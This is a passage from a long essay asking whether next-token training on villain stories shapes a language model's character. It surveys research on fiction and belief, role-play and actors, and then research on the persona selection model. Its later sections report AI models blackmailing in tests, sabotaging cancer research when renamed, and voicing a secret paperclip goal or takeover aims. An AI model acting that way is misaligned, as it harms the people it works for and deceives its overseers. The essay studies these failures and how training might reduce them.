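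Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. *Pretense and imagination* (Liao and Gendler, 2011) reviews several objections to Leslie's theory. One is that rats and dogs signal when a fight is only play, yet rats seem unlikely to have the concept of pretending. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination* (2011, revised 2026) describes the philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan's more radical view that imagining needs no special state of mind. On his view, imagining that Harry Potter studies at Hogwarts can simply be believing that a fictional character called Harry Potter studies there.

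These disputes don't cast doubt on people's ability to tell make-believe from reality. There is strong evidence that they do so reliably from an early age. Liao and Gendler report that even 15-month-olds show few signs of confusing a prop with what it stands for, and that three-year-olds can explain that a child can stroke a real dog but not a pretend one.

### What gets through anyway

Tamar Gendler named both the success and the failure of this separation. In *On the relation between pretense and belief* (2003), she calls the success "quarantining", meaning that events in a game have effects only within the game. A child who spills pretend tea doesn't expect a wet table, and someone who imagines winning the lottery doesn't expect to find the money in the bank.

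Gendler pairs quarantining with mirroring, which means that whatever the players in a game of pretend have not specified works as it does in the real world. Mirroring helps explain why labelling a story as fiction did so little to protect readers' beliefs in the persuasion experiments, since readers use what they know of the real world to fill out a story and assume that the author did too.

Gendler calls this failure contagion, in which imagined content directly affects a person's real attitudes or behaviour. Someone who has imagined a monster in a closet may hesitate to open the door. In *Imaginative contagion*, she suggests that this is more common than people have recognised. Some of her examples come from research on social priming, the field that produced the unreliable finding about professors and football hooligans, so it is hard to know how common contagion is.

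The evidence about emotions is better. Nichols and Stich describe a four-year-old who refused to pretend that a monster was coming, because it was "too scary". They also cite an experiment in which men's heart rates rose when they imagined their partners having sex with someone else.

The hardest case for the first safeguard is a 1986 experiment by the psychologist Paul Rozin, which Gendler describes in *Alief and Belief* (2008). People watched sugar being put into two bottles, then chose which bottle to label "sugar" and which to label "sodium cyanide". *Head versus heart* (Rozin, Grant and colleagues, 2007) reports that most of them were more reluctant to drink sugar water made from the bottle labelled cyanide, even though they knew that both bottles contained sugar.

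Four years later, Rozin's team tried a label that said "not sodium cyanide, not poison". *The Sympathetic Magical Law of Similarity, Nominal Realism and Neglect of Negatives* reports that people were still somewhat reluctant to choose or consume what was in the bottle. They knew the label was true, but it still made them think of poison.

Gendler explains the reluctance with a new concept, alief. An alief is an automatic combination of a thought, a feeling and a readiness to act, and it can conflict with what a person believes. Rozin's participants believed that the bottle contained sugar, but had an alief like "cyanide, dangerous, avoid". Some philosophers doubt that alief is a separate kind of mental state, but Rozin's result needs explaining either way.

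If the word "not" couldn't cancel the association with poison, the word "fiction" probably can't cancel every association that a story creates. But Rozin's participants only felt uneasy. They did not come to believe that the sugar was poisonous, let alone acquire a new goal. A similar effect from Tern's story might make a reader slightly wary of pump controllers, which is very different from making her want to deceive her own parents.

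The unease may also have little influence on important decisions. Rozin and colleagues asked some people how they felt about contact with harmless but unpleasant objects, and others how much they would pay to avoid it. People were much less likely to acknowledge any reluctance when the question involved money. However, they were answering a questionnaire about imagined situations, and some may have felt uneasy but been too embarrassed to put a price on it.

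Marking a story as make-believe therefore protects readers' beliefs about particular events very well, their general beliefs poorly and their feelings hardly at all. How well it protects their aims is less clear. A reader of *Othello* has no reason to adopt Iago's hatred of Othello, because she knows that Othello doesn't exist. But a general taste for manipulating people could apply just as well to her colleagues, and none of these theories explains why she wouldn't carry it over from the story into her own life.

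### Remembering where an idea came from

The label "make-believe" also helps little if the reader later forgets that it applied. Source monitoring is the process of working out where a memory came from, such as an experience, a conversation, a dream or a book. In an influential account, *Source Monitoring*, Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993) argue that people usually have to infer a memory's source from its qualities, such as how much visual detail it contains and how well it fits with other things they know.

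These inferences can go wrong. Johnson and colleagues discuss cases in which people mistake someone else's idea for their own or come to treat fiction as fact.

*Memory of fictional information* (2023) proposes two further ways in which people keep fact and fiction apart. One is to reason from the content, since a memory of a talking dragon almost certainly comes from a story. The other is a direct link in memory between the information and the idea of fiction. Reasoning from content is much less reliable for realistic fiction, such as an office novel in which everyone pads their expenses.

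Distraction seems to weaken this safeguard. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues gave people crime reports and told them that everything in red print was false. Some had to do another task while reading. These distracted readers recommended longer prison sentences when the false statements made the crime sound worse, and they were more likely to remember false statements as true. This fits Gilbert's theory that people believe what they read by default.

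Gilbert's experiment may overstate the danger for readers of fiction. His participants had no other information about the criminals to check the false statements against. Novel readers also don't usually have a second task to do as they read, though an exciting plot might take up much of their attention.

Reminders about a source can help people correct for its influence. Liao and Gendler describe a study in which television changed people's beliefs about how common crime is, but less when researchers had prompted them to think of television as a possible influence. Other reminders have failed, including Marsh and Fazio's warning to students that the stories they were reading contained errors.

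There is good evidence that people keep track of where they learned things, and that they sometimes get it wrong. But even a perfect memory for sources would probably do little to stop a villain from influencing someone's character. Remembering a source helps when a person stops to ask whether a claim is true, but people rarely ask where they got a habit, and knowing the answer doesn't necessarily get rid of it. A man may keep swaggering even though he knows he copied the swagger from gangster films.

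### Judging the villain

A reader's disapproval of a villain could protect her from his influence even if she forgot he was fictional. The best-known evidence that readers apply their own morals to fiction is imaginative resistance, their difficulty accepting some of a story's moral claims.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imaginative Resistance* quotes a short story by the philosopher Brian Weatherson. Jack and Jill are arguing in the fast lane of a motorway and holding up the traffic, and a driver called Craig shoots them. The narrator says that Craig did the right thing, because they should have argued somewhere else. Readers easily accept the argument, the traffic jam and the killing, but not the claim that Craig was right. Gendler observes that readers take such a claim as merely the narrator's opinion, and feel like replying "That's what you think".

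In 1757, David Hume wrote that he could happily read old poems in which princesses fetched their own water, but he objected to poems that described vicious behaviour without condemning it: "I cannot, nor is it proper I should, enter into such sentiments."

Philosophers disagree about whether readers are unable or unwilling to accept these claims. Kendall Walton thinks they are unable. He argues that whether an act is wrong depends on what happened. If so, readers can't make sense of a world where Craig does the same thing for the same reason but is right to do it.

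Gendler's original theory was that readers are unwilling to imagine that Craig was right. People regularly learn about the real world from realistic novels, such as the symptoms of a disease from a story about doctors. She suggests that readers refuse to see Craig as right because they don't want to bring that way of looking at things back into real life. If she is correct, their resistance is direct evidence of a boundary between fiction and the self, because they are rejecting a view to avoid adopting it themselves.

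This protection has gaps. Readers resist a story's approval of bad conduct, but they easily imagine the conduct itself. The story about Tern doesn't indicate whether the lie was wrong, so readers have no approval to resist and must supply any disapproval themselves.

Readers may also fail to notice that there is anything to judge. The philosopher Bradford Skow gives the example of *My Side of the Mountain*, a children's novel in which a 14-year-old runs away to live alone in the wild. Months later his father finds him, admires how well he is doing and goes home the next day. Skow did not question the father's behaviour when he first read the book, though he thinks many readers would call it bad parenting if they thought about it. He concludes that people resist a moral judgement only when the story or the situation draws their attention to whether it is correct. If he is right, a story that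 treats minor dishonesty as normal could influence readers more easily than one that openly defends murder.

In experiments, readers' willingness to accept the same immoral claim also varied with the story's genre. They may accept things in an Aztec myth that they would reject in a realistic novel.

Finally, resistance depends on the reader's own morals. The audiences that cheered the Klansmen in *The Birth of a Nation* presumably felt little resistance to the film's view of the Klan. The philosopher Adriana Clavel-Vazquez argues that sexism also affects whom audiences resist. She suggests that they warm to Walter White of *Breaking Bad* more readily than to equally wicked women because the women also violate expectations about how women should behave.

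### The case for sympathising with villains

Some philosophers think that overcoming this resistance can be valuable. A. W. Eaton defends a version of immoralism, the view that a work's moral flaws can make it better art. Eaton focuses on "rough heroes", who do terrible things on purpose, with little remorse and no adequate excuse, but whose stories still make audiences like them. Eaton considers the conflict between condemning such a character and liking him an artistic achievement.

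Immoralists can also argue that a viewer who sympathises with a bad character may learn more than one who condemns him from the start. A viewer persuaded by Walter White's reasoning may understand how an apparently decent man talks himself into murder, and may recognise the same excuses when she makes them herself.

But this lesson depends on the viewer's own values. She has learned how people go wrong only if she still thinks White went wrong. If she ends up agreeing with him, the series has corrupted her, at least in this respect. The immoralist's argument therefore works best for people whose moral character is already fairly secure.

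There is little evidence on whether such lessons carry over into life. Liao and Gendler mention a study in which people who encountered armed robbery in a video game then thought it was more likely in the real world, but did not change their attitudes to assault, rape or murder. If fiction generally has such narrow effects, it may be a poor way to improve people's morals, but stories about villains may also be less likely to corrupt them.

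There is also little direct evidence that moral judgement protects readers. One study, also in Liao and Gendler's review, found that films showing smoking in a positive light made young people more inclined to smoke, but not when an anti-smoking message came first and gave them a reason to disapprove. Similarly, research on suicide found that deaths did not rise after the suicide of a celebrity whom the public considered a villain. Neither finding proves that disapproval was the cause. The anti-smoking message might have worked by making viewers more suspicious of the film.

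### A self that formed earlier

Hume attributed a reader's moral judgements to "long custom". He thought people get used to approving of some things and condemning others, and can change these feelings only with a violent effort. Aristotle also gave habit a central role, arguing that people become just by doing just things.

Most people would probably say they got their values from their families and friends, from what happened when they behaved badly, and from years of practice. The experiments on children's lying fit this view, since a real adult's lie affected school-age children but stories about liars had no detectable effect. Kaufman and Libby's mirror experiment also suggests that a sense of self can limit how much a story affects its reader.

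This evidence is indirect. The experiments on lying differed in too many ways to allow a fair comparison between real adults and fictional liars. The mirror experiment was brief and did not test how people develop a self. Researchers can't raise one group of children on books and another on human company, so nobody has measured how much each contributes to a person's values.

Real life is still likely to matter more than fiction, because a child experiences the consequences of her own behaviour. If she snatches a toy, she sees the other child cry, has to give the toy back, and may find that nobody wants to play with her the next day. A book about a thief can describe such consequences, but they don't result from anything she did.

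Readers also return to real life when the story ends. The girl who reads about Tern will put the book down and go to dinner with people who expect her to tell the truth. If she tries out one of Tern's lies, they may catch her, which gives her some protection even if her values are not yet settled.

The safeguard is weaker for very young children, who have had less time to develop values, and for people isolated from anyone who would challenge them. An established character can also make a story more dangerous, as it did for someone who saw *The Birth of a Nation* after growing up among admirers of the Klan.

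### Not having to play the part

A reader can follow every step of Iago's plot without deceiving anybody. This could help keep fiction apart from the self, because people may learn habits mainly from what they do. Plato had a related worry about the effects of performing bad characters.

Nichols and Stich offer a little evidence that playing a part need not be harmful. They asked ten students to act out scenes such as a meal in a fancy restaurant. One student played a very rude diner, and another played a waiter who cut off a customer's head with a Japanese sword. In interviews afterwards, the first said he would never behave like that in a real restaurant, and the second said he would never be so careless with a sword.

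Their explanation is that people who pretend act on a real desire to behave as the game requires, not on the character's desires. The waiter wanted to play an amusing scene and had no wish to kill anyone. But these were single sessions with a handful of student volunteers, and the researchers relied on the students' own accounts. We can't infer anything from the results about someone who plays the same villain every day for years, or who is praised whenever he does it well.

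Not having to perform a part can't protect readers if performing it is harmless. It would be an important safeguard only if repeated performance changes people in ways that reading does not.

### A child who learns everything from villain stories

A thought experiment can help show how these safeguards depend on one another. Imagine a girl who grows up alone in a house where machines feed her and read to her all day. Every story is about a liar, a poisoner or a tyrant. Somehow she learns to understand the language, but nobody ever talks to her, plays with her or reacts to anything she does. At twelve, she leaves the house and walks into a town.

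She would know more about good behaviour than one might expect. Lies only work on people who expect the truth, so her stories would be full of trusting victims and kept promises. Many narrators would also condemn the villains. She could probably explain why people think lying is wrong, but she would never have had a friend to lie to, or seen anyone hurt by something she had done.

Her ability to recognise make-believe would not help much. A child who pretends that a banana is a telephone already knows what bananas and telephones are. This girl would know about people only from the stories. Even if she understood that a particular poisoner was invented, she would have no other evidence about how common poisoners are.

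Remembering her sources wouldn't help a reader who knew about people only from villain stories. She could judge one villain only by what the narrators of other villain stories had said. If a charming murderer told his own story and defended what he did, she would have no experience of her own to check his account against.

She would never have played a villain's part, but this would protect her only until she wanted something, such as food or company. Most of the ways she knew to get it would be those of the villains and their victims.

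A girl raised in complete isolation on stories about villains might still turn out to be kind. Children may be born with some tendency towards sympathy, and the first person she saw crying might affect her more than all the stories had. Nobody knows, and the isolation would also harm her in many ways unrelated to the stories.

Changing the example helps separate the effect of the girl's isolation from the effect of the stories. If she had the same books but also a loving family and friends, most people would worry much less about her. If she grew up alone with stories about saints, they would still worry, because she would have heard about generosity without ever sharing anything. These are only intuitions, but they suggest her relationships would matter more than the books.

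The fourth safeguard, an earlier self that real life continues to shape, therefore seems to matter most. Moral judgement comes second. It is how that self responds to a particular villain, so it depends on the values the reader already has. Marking a story as make-believe is essential for keeping its events out of a reader's beliefs, but does less to protect her character. Remembering sources adds only a little, and there is too little evidence here to say how much it matters that readers don't have to perform.

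This is a problem for the second premise. The safeguard with the strongest evidence, marking something as make-believe, mainly prevents mistakes about what really happened. There is much weaker evidence for the safeguard that probably does most to stop readers from becoming like villains.

The order of events may matter too. Suppose the girl met her loving family only at twelve, after years of these stories. Her family could still teach her a great deal, but at first she would interpret their kindness based on what she had learned from the villains, and might wonder what they wanted from her.

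## Whether next-word training resembles reading, reciting or writing

People who read about a villain don't have to speak the villain's lines, which is the last of the five possible safeguards. Next-token training may remove this safeguard because it adjusts a model towards producing those lines itself. Someone who rejects the villain-reading argument can therefore say that a model in training is less like a reader than like an actor who rehearses the murderer's part every evening for years. Whether this comparison is fair depends partly on the arithmetic of training and partly on how rehearsal affects people.

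### One step of training

Next-token training reduces a number called the loss. For a text of n tokens, it is

loss = − log p(token 1) − log p(token 2 | token 1) − … − log p(token n | tokens 1 to n−1)

Each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the vertical bar means "given". A token adds nothing to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 100%, and a lot if the model gave it almost none.

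In the story about Tern, Ruth has just asked how the pump did, and the next word is "Perfectly". Suppose that the model gives this word a probability of 2%. With natural logarithms, the word then adds 3.91 to the loss. Training raises the probability to 3%, and the word now adds only 3.51. (A single real step would usually change the probability much less, so this jump stands for the combined effect of many.)

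The probability of the lie at this point in the story has risen from 2% to 3%. The combined probability of all other words that could have opened Tern's answer, including honest ones such as "Badly", has fallen from 98% to 97%. Because the model uses the same parameters for every text, some probabilities in other texts will also have changed slightly. These might include the probability that a robot lies in a different story, or that an assistant tells a user that faulty code works. The formula doesn't determine how far the change spreads or in which direction.

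But the model has not lied. In pretraining, the next word comes from the document, whatever the model would have chosen, so nobody hears the model's answer and nothing happens because of it. The formula also has no term for whether a statement is true or whether a character gets away with a lie. If Osman had caught Tern lying in the next sentence, "Perfectly" would have added the same amount to the loss.

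Tern's answer, "Perfectly", is a lie only because the pump failed. A model could learn to predict that word because Tern has a motive to lie and has already erased the record, or just because people usually give cheerful answers to questions about pumps. Training on one story could teach either lesson, but thousands of varied stories could favour the first, because a model that uses the motive will predict them better.

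Training pushes the model to match how often characters like Tern lie, not to treat the lie as certain. Suppose a model is trained on a hundred similar stories with no clue to tell them apart, and the AI lies in 30 of them and confesses in 70. The average loss on the answer is lowest, at 0.61, when the model gives lying a probability of 30%, and would rise to 1.64 at 90%. An actor who learns Tern's part, by contrast, has to say "Perfectly" every night. Adding more stories about honest AIs would lower the probability the model gives to lying.

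### Speaking as the villain

The worry about speaking a villain's lines goes back at least to Plato's *Republic*. In it, Socrates points out that Homer tells the opening of the *Iliad* in two ways. Homer first reports in his own voice that the priest Chryses came to beg for his daughter's release, and then speaks as if he were Chryses. Socrates calls the second way imitation, and he shows the difference by retelling the scene with every speech reported rather than quoted.

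Socrates, planning the education of an ideal city's guardians, doesn't want them to imitate anything shameful "lest from the imitation they imbibe the reality". He says imitations kept up from youth "settle down into habits" of body, speech and thought. A decent man will happily speak as a good character but is reluctant to speak as a worse one. He disdains such types "unless it be for jest", in the translation in Biblical Performance Criticism's *Plato on Imitation* (2011).

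By this standard, "Tern erased the record" is narration and "Perfectly" is imitation. A cautious follower of Plato could change Tern's answer to "Tern assured Ruth that the pump had run all night", so that anyone reading the story aloud would not have to speak as a liar. It is less clear that this would help a model, because next-token training has it predict the narrator's words in the same way as Tern's, and a description alone can change what a model does, as with the Pangolin chatbot.

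Plato thought that listening could be harmful too. Earlier in the same discussion, Socrates wants to ban tales in which gods and heroes do wrong, because a man who believes such tales will be "very lenient with his own misdeeds". He can be harmed this way without performing the tales himself, and the harm that Turner fears doesn't require performance either.

Aristotle takes a more favourable view of imitation in *Poetics*. He says that people are the most imitative of creatures and that children first learn by imitating. He adds that people enjoy accurate likenesses of things they would hate to see, such as dead bodies, because they enjoy learning. On this view, a convincing Tern could help people understand liars, and someone could enjoy getting Tern right without finding lying attractive.

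That is a good reply to the claim that all imitation of bad things corrupts, but Aristotle is explaining here why people like poetry, not how playing cowards for twenty years would affect an actor. His own view that people become just by doing just things gives Plato some support, if saying a liar's lines counts as doing something dishonest. Perhaps it doesn't, since an actor who says a false line to another actor deceives nobody.

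### What people come to believe after arguing for it

Psychologists have tested a milder version of Plato's claim, sometimes under the slogan "saying is believing". In 1954, Irving Janis and Bert King had people give talks supporting opinions they did not necessarily hold. PsyBlog's *How To Encourage People To Change Their Own Minds* describes how one person spoke while two others listened, then they swapped and moved to a new topic. The topics were how many cinemas would still be open in three years, how much meat would be available, and when somebody would find a cure for the common cold.

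According to Joseph's 1970 thesis reviewing this research, *Effects of Emotional Role-Playing in Modifying Study Habits and Attitude*, the speakers' opinions on cinemas and meat changed more than the listeners'. On the common cold, both groups' opinions changed about equally, though speaking tended to make those who had changed their opinion more confident.

King and Janis went on to compare something close to reading, reciting and writing. Three groups received the same script, which argued that they would soon be drafted and serve a year longer than current recruits. One group read it silently, another read it aloud, and the third read it silently and then improvised a talk. Those who read aloud were much more satisfied with their performance than the improvisers, but only improvising significantly increased belief in the message. If this result were reliable, reciting a villain's lines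 would be about as safe as reading them, and inventing new ones would be riskier.

Improvising does not seem to have a reliable advantage in changing attitudes. Joseph quotes the psychologist Philip Zimbardo, whose 1965 experiment found no such advantage and who listed other failures. An earlier attempt to repeat the result had found no effect. In another study, people who improvised changed their attitudes less than people who imitated somebody else's improvisation.

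There is much better evidence that arguing for a view has some effect. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, recruited 4,898 people through 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Students spent up to five minutes writing in favour of a policy they would normally oppose, such as higher tuition fees. Their support for it rose by about one point on a nine-point scale, compared with about half a point among students who wrote about something else, so arguing for the policy accounts for roughly half a point. The average among those who argued for it was still only about 2.6 afterwards, so most remained firmly against the policy.

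The experiment tested whether free choice matters. According to the theory of cognitive dissonance, people feel uncomfortable when they act against their opinions, and they often relieve the discomfort by changing those opinions. They should do this more when they can't blame someone else for what they did. The researchers therefore reminded some students that the task was voluntary and told others to start. The reminder made students feel freer to refuse, but support for the policy rose almost equally in both groups, by 1.00 point with the reminder and 0.97 without it. A model has no choice about what it predicts, and this result gives no reason to think that a lack of choice would protect it.

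Writing an essay on tuition fees is quite different from Tern's answer, "Perfectly", though. The students had to think of reasons, and they believed that a university committee would read them. Tern's answer includes no reason for lying. The experiment is a closer match for a villain who explains himself at length, such as the narrator of a murderer's memoir.

Playing a character can also make someone less like that character. Joseph describes an experiment in which Janis and Leon Mann had 14 young women act out scenes as a patient who learns that she has lung cancer, while others listened to a recording of such a session. Acting the part changed smoking habits and attitudes more than listening did. The women who acted became more anxious to avoid the fate of the patient, who had smoked until she fell ill. By the same logic, playing a liar who loses everything might make someone more honest.

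Other research suggests that people can argue for a view without taking it on. *Persuasive Effects of Role Play on Students' Attitude and Behavior*, a summary from NARST, an association for research on science teaching, reports that students who played assigned roles in a debate used them to try out arguments and did not simply adopt their characters' views.

None of these exercises lasted long enough to test Plato's claim about habits. One study in Joseph's review followed people for over a year, in a factory where 23 workers became foremen and 35 became union stewards. The new foremen grew more favourable to management and the new stewards to the union, though their earlier attitudes had barely predicted who would get which job. Foremen who later lost the job tended to return to their old opinions. A role can evidently change people, but in this case it did not become second nature. The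 foremen were also not pretending, since they had real authority and an interest in keeping it.

### Actors in character

Actors speak as other people for a living, so they should be a good test of what this does to the self. Brown, Cockett and Yuan (2019), in *The neuroscience of Romeo and Juliet*, scanned the brains of 15 university-trained actors while they silently answered questions such as "Would you go to a party you were not invited to?", once as themselves and once as Romeo or Juliet. In character, the actors had less activity in frontal brain areas that help people think about themselves, which Brown and colleagues interpret as a possible "loss of self".

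That phrase sounds too strong in light of another part of the experiment. The actors, who were Canadian, also answered as themselves in a British accent, and activity fell in a similar but weaker way. Somebody who puts on an accent keeps her own opinions, and in a practice session the actors gave much the same answers in either voice. Activity in these areas can therefore fall while a person's values stay intact. The actors may also have been less used to making up answers for Romeo than to giving their own.

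Greaves (2026), in *Theatre-Neuroscience*, reviews a second study, in which actors wore portable scanners while rehearsing *A Midsummer Night's Dream*. Their brains responded less to hearing their own names when they were acting than during other tasks. Researchers are now repeating the *Romeo and Juliet* experiment.

Both studies measured actors while they were playing a part, so they don't show whether the role had any effect on them afterwards. There is a little evidence of after-effects in people who only imagined being someone else. *Could Acting Training Improve Social Cognition and Emotional Control* cites work by Meyer and colleagues in which people's descriptions of their own traits, and even their memories, became more like those of a person whose perspective they had taken.

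Acting theorists speak of a "split consciousness", in which the actor is himself and somebody else at the same time. An actor playing Romeo has to remember where the edge of the stage is, while Romeo thinks only of Juliet. His awareness of the stage may be much of what keeps the part separate from the self.

### Predicting a line and agreeing with it

Defenders of the villain-reading argument can reply that human readers predict words too. When a father stops just before the last word of a familiar bedtime story, his daughter will supply it. A reader who has followed Tern through the night probably expects the lie before Ruth has finished her question. Defenders can argue that predicting a villain's words doesn't corrupt people, because crime novels would otherwise have done a great deal of damage.

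Predicting a line is also different from endorsing it. Ruth would be better off if she could predict Tern's lies, because she would check the pump. A model that gave "Perfectly" a low probability would understand the story less well without being any more honest.

This reply works for Tern but is incomplete for the assistant. A person can predict what others will say and decide separately what to say herself. When a base model produces text, a program picks each word using the same probabilities that training adjusted. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains that developers can turn a base model into a rough assistant by giving it the beginning of a conversation between a user and an assistant to continue. The assistant's answer is one more predicted line, so if the model predicts that this assistant will lie as Tern does, it will produce lies, even though it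 never agreed with Tern.

Post-training changes those expectations, and what the changes imply about the character matters. Marks and colleagues compare a child praised for bullying, who learns to bully, with one praised for playing a bully in a school play, who learns to act. A story about Tern looks more like the school play, as long as the model learns to expect the lie from Tern and not from AIs in general.

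### The novelist's own opinions

Novelists seem to offer the most reassuring comparison, because they invent murderers and work out what they would say while living ordinary lives themselves. They contribute more to a character than an actor, who has a script, and far more than a reader. Marks and colleagues describe a pretrained model as "somewhat like an author", because continuing a story requires it to model what each character believes and wants.

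A novelist has opinions separate from her characters'. She knows she disapproves of the murderer in her book, and she had reasons for inventing him. If her letters start to sound like him, she or her friends may notice. Comparing next-word training to writing fiction is reassuring only if a model also has some standpoint of its own while it writes the villain.

An experiment by Marks and colleagues gives limited evidence on this question. They wrote messages in which a user tosses a coin to decide which of two tasks an AI will do. One was among the tasks Claude Sonnet 4.5 most prefers, such as a probability puzzle, and the other among those it least prefers, such as planning to poison a city's water. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it. In one example, Claude wrote the result that led to the puzzle 88% of the time and the other result 1%. The base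 model from which Anthropic made Claude usually gave each result a probability of about 50%.

The base model made the better prediction, because a coin flip doesn't depend on which outcome anyone prefers. Claude was behaving more like a novelist who won't let anything bad happen to her favourite character. Post-training had given it something like a point of view, which affected its writing even when it was continuing the user's words.

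The base model's result is weaker evidence that it had no point of view. The researchers chose the tasks to match the preferences of the finished Claude, and there is no reason to expect a base model to share them. It might have had other preferences that this test would miss. Still, the training loss would not give it a single opinion about lying. To predict a story well, it has to model the author as well as the characters, including an author's disapproval of a villain. The next document may be by a propagandist who admires the same conduct, and the model has to predict that too. Unlike a novelist, who writes many characters from one standpoint, a base model has to write from every author's standpoint.

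### An apprentice who learns by guessing

Next-word training most resembles writing, provided that the writer is an apprentice and not an established novelist. Such an apprentice might learn by covering each page of other people's books and uncovering it one word at a time. She estimates how likely each possible next word is, then adjusts her sense of what was likely once she sees the actual word. After reading enough books this way, she can continue almost any page in the style of its author, which is a writer's skill.

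Next-word training is more like a writer's apprenticeship than like ordinary reading or reciting. A reader can follow Iago without being able to write a line for him. A reciter learns one fixed script, while a model learns how likely many different continuations are. The exception is a text repeated often in the training data, such as a famous speech, which a model may learn almost word for word.

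The objection is correct that training removes the protection readers get from never having to produce the villain's words. The human evidence suggests that this protection matters fairly little for an adult with settled views, who may shift by half a point on a nine-point scale after writing against her own opinion. It could matter more for a learner who started with no views and had no life apart from the books.

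Language models train on far more text than a person could read in a lifetime. Someone who read for an hour a day at 250 words a minute would get through about 330 million words in 60 years, and would need some 3,000 such lifetimes to read a trillion. Developers train models on trillions of tokens. The experiments on people measured the effect of one essay or one afternoon in a role. Multiplying their results by a million would be a mistake, because opposite influences might cancel out, or a consistent one might build up into an effect that no experiment on people could reveal.

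Training also differs from acting in what is repeated. An actor rehearses the same few hundred lines many times. A model may be trained on a particular story only once or twice, but it is trained on many stories by different authors that share a situation, such as a machine hiding a fault from its engineers. It therefore gets less practice than an actor at any one villain's lines and more at what such villains have in common.

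People choose what to read and can stop when they want. A novelist writing about a murderer can likewise put the manuscript aside for a month. A model in pretraining receives whatever document comes next, whether it is a soup recipe or another villain story.

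## Whether a model has a settled character before it meets the story

The girl who reads about Tern, the lying pump controller, had opinions about lying before she opened the book. Having a settled character before reading is probably the human reader's most important safeguard. A language model develops in the opposite order. It is trained on stories about Iago, the Terminator and thousands of characters like Tern in pretraining, when it has no fixed role, and developers shape its assistant persona afterwards.

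In *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, the writer Ed Finn (2026) compares this to parents telling their toddlers about every terrible decision in history and only occasionally about something going right. The comparison exaggerates how grim the training text is as a whole, since it also includes etiquette guides, letters of apology and many stories about decent people. Finn is more convincing about stories in which the main character is an AI.

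The order is also less strict than it used to be. Marks and colleagues point out that pretraining text now contains a lot about earlier chatbots, so a base model may have a fairly detailed idea of a helpful AI assistant before post-training begins. But it also has an idea of Tern, and training has not yet made either character its usual role.

A character formed after a model has read stories of misbehaviour could still keep it from imitating them. A woman who grew up among thieves and became honest at thirty can hear about a burglary without wanting to commit one. The test is whether she stays honest when she faces a temptation nobody prepared her for. For a model, the equivalent is a situation that its post-training didn't cover.

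### The persona selection model

According to the persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues set out in February 2026, pretraining teaches a model to simulate a huge range of characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. Post-training then picks out and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished chatbot behaves. On this account, post-training makes the Assistant much more likely to answer than the other characters, but it doesn't build a self from nothing or delete Tern.

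Some of the evidence comes from features, which are patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to particular concepts. Features for secrecy, sarcasm and flattery are active when a model processes text in which people show those traits. When researchers strengthen one of these features, the Assistant shows the trait too. The model therefore seems to use the same concepts for the Assistant as for the characters it reads about.

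Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found something similar for the persona as a whole. They prompted three models to play 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and jester, and recorded the models' internal activity for each. The activity differed most in how closely it resembled that of the default assistant. When the researchers shifted base models' activity toward the assistant's, the models increasingly described themselves as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. Much of the assistant's character seems to come from the same pretraining text that contains the villains.

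A person presumably uses the same concept of lying to think about Iago and about herself, so these shared concepts don't show that villains' traits carry over to the assistant. Marks and colleagues add that inherited features may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case researchers would overestimate how common inherited features are.

Marks and colleagues describe a case in which someone asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants and wrote the start of its reasoning for it. That text said it should be careful not to reveal "my secret goal of". Claude continued with "making paperclips", and then gave the user an ordinary answer. An AI that takes over the world to make paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI risk. The researchers find it extremely implausible that any part of Claude's post-training would have encouraged this goal, so they conclude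 that the model drew on AI characters from pretraining.

This is good evidence of where the answer came from but poor evidence that Claude wanted paperclips, because the opening already said that there was a secret goal, and most people who had to finish that sentence would also use something they had read. It does show that a model can draw on what it has read when post-training has supplied no answer. Marks and colleagues also report that assistants early in post-training sometimes say they want to take over the world for the sake of paperclips.

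They are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour the Assistant's character explains. At one extreme, the underlying network might have aims of its own and use the Assistant as a mask. At the other, it might be like a computer's operating system, which runs the character but has no aims of its own. They also describe possibilities in between. For example, a model trained to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics might learn to switch from a well-informed character to one whose knowledge ends in 2020. The user would be misled even though neither character had lied.

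A story might also change a good character that was already settled. A model that continues a conversation as if it were a novel might write the Assistant as sincerely helpful for many pages and then corrupt it, as *Breaking Bad* does with Walter White.

### Three explanations for the blackmail

Claude's blackmail in tests is the best-studied case in which post-training seems to have left a gap. Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. Training meant to make Claude behave well might have accidentally rewarded such conduct. Training for other purposes, such as coding, might have had bad side effects. Or the safety training might not have covered such situations, so Claude fell back on its pretraining prior.

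Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat, but the blackmail test gave Claude an email account and left it to act alone. Anthropic's researchers now think that this difference was largely responsible for the blackmail.

They have several reasons for this view. Better safety data greatly reduced misconduct. So did extra documents that changed what the model expected of AIs, even when the later training stayed the same. These gains lasted through reinforcement learning, the stage in which developers reward good answers. A comparison model trained without the extra documents also improved during that stage. If post-training had been causing the misconduct, one would expect more of it to increase the misconduct.

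That last argument works better against the first explanation than against the second. In the run described, a smaller model practised only on tasks chosen to make it less harmful, so the run can't show whether months of practice at coding and other tasks would have made blackmail more likely.

A test that varied the AI's name more directly supports the idea of a fallback character. In a scenario where an AI has a chance to sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the prompt gave the AI a randomly chosen name instead of calling it Claude, though it still misbehaved fairly often as Claude. Part of the model's good behaviour therefore seems to belong to a character called Claude and may not fully carry over when the same model is given another name, whereas most people behave much the same when someone calls them by the wrong name.

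### Fourteen million tokens of good examples

If the model was relying on what it expected of AIs, giving it better expectations should improve its behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues tested this with synthetic document fine-tuning, further training on machine-written documents that resemble ordinary text. They gave a base model Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave, and had it write stories about AIs that behave as the constitution describes. The stories were clearly fictional, and the researchers did not target them at blackmail or the other test situations.

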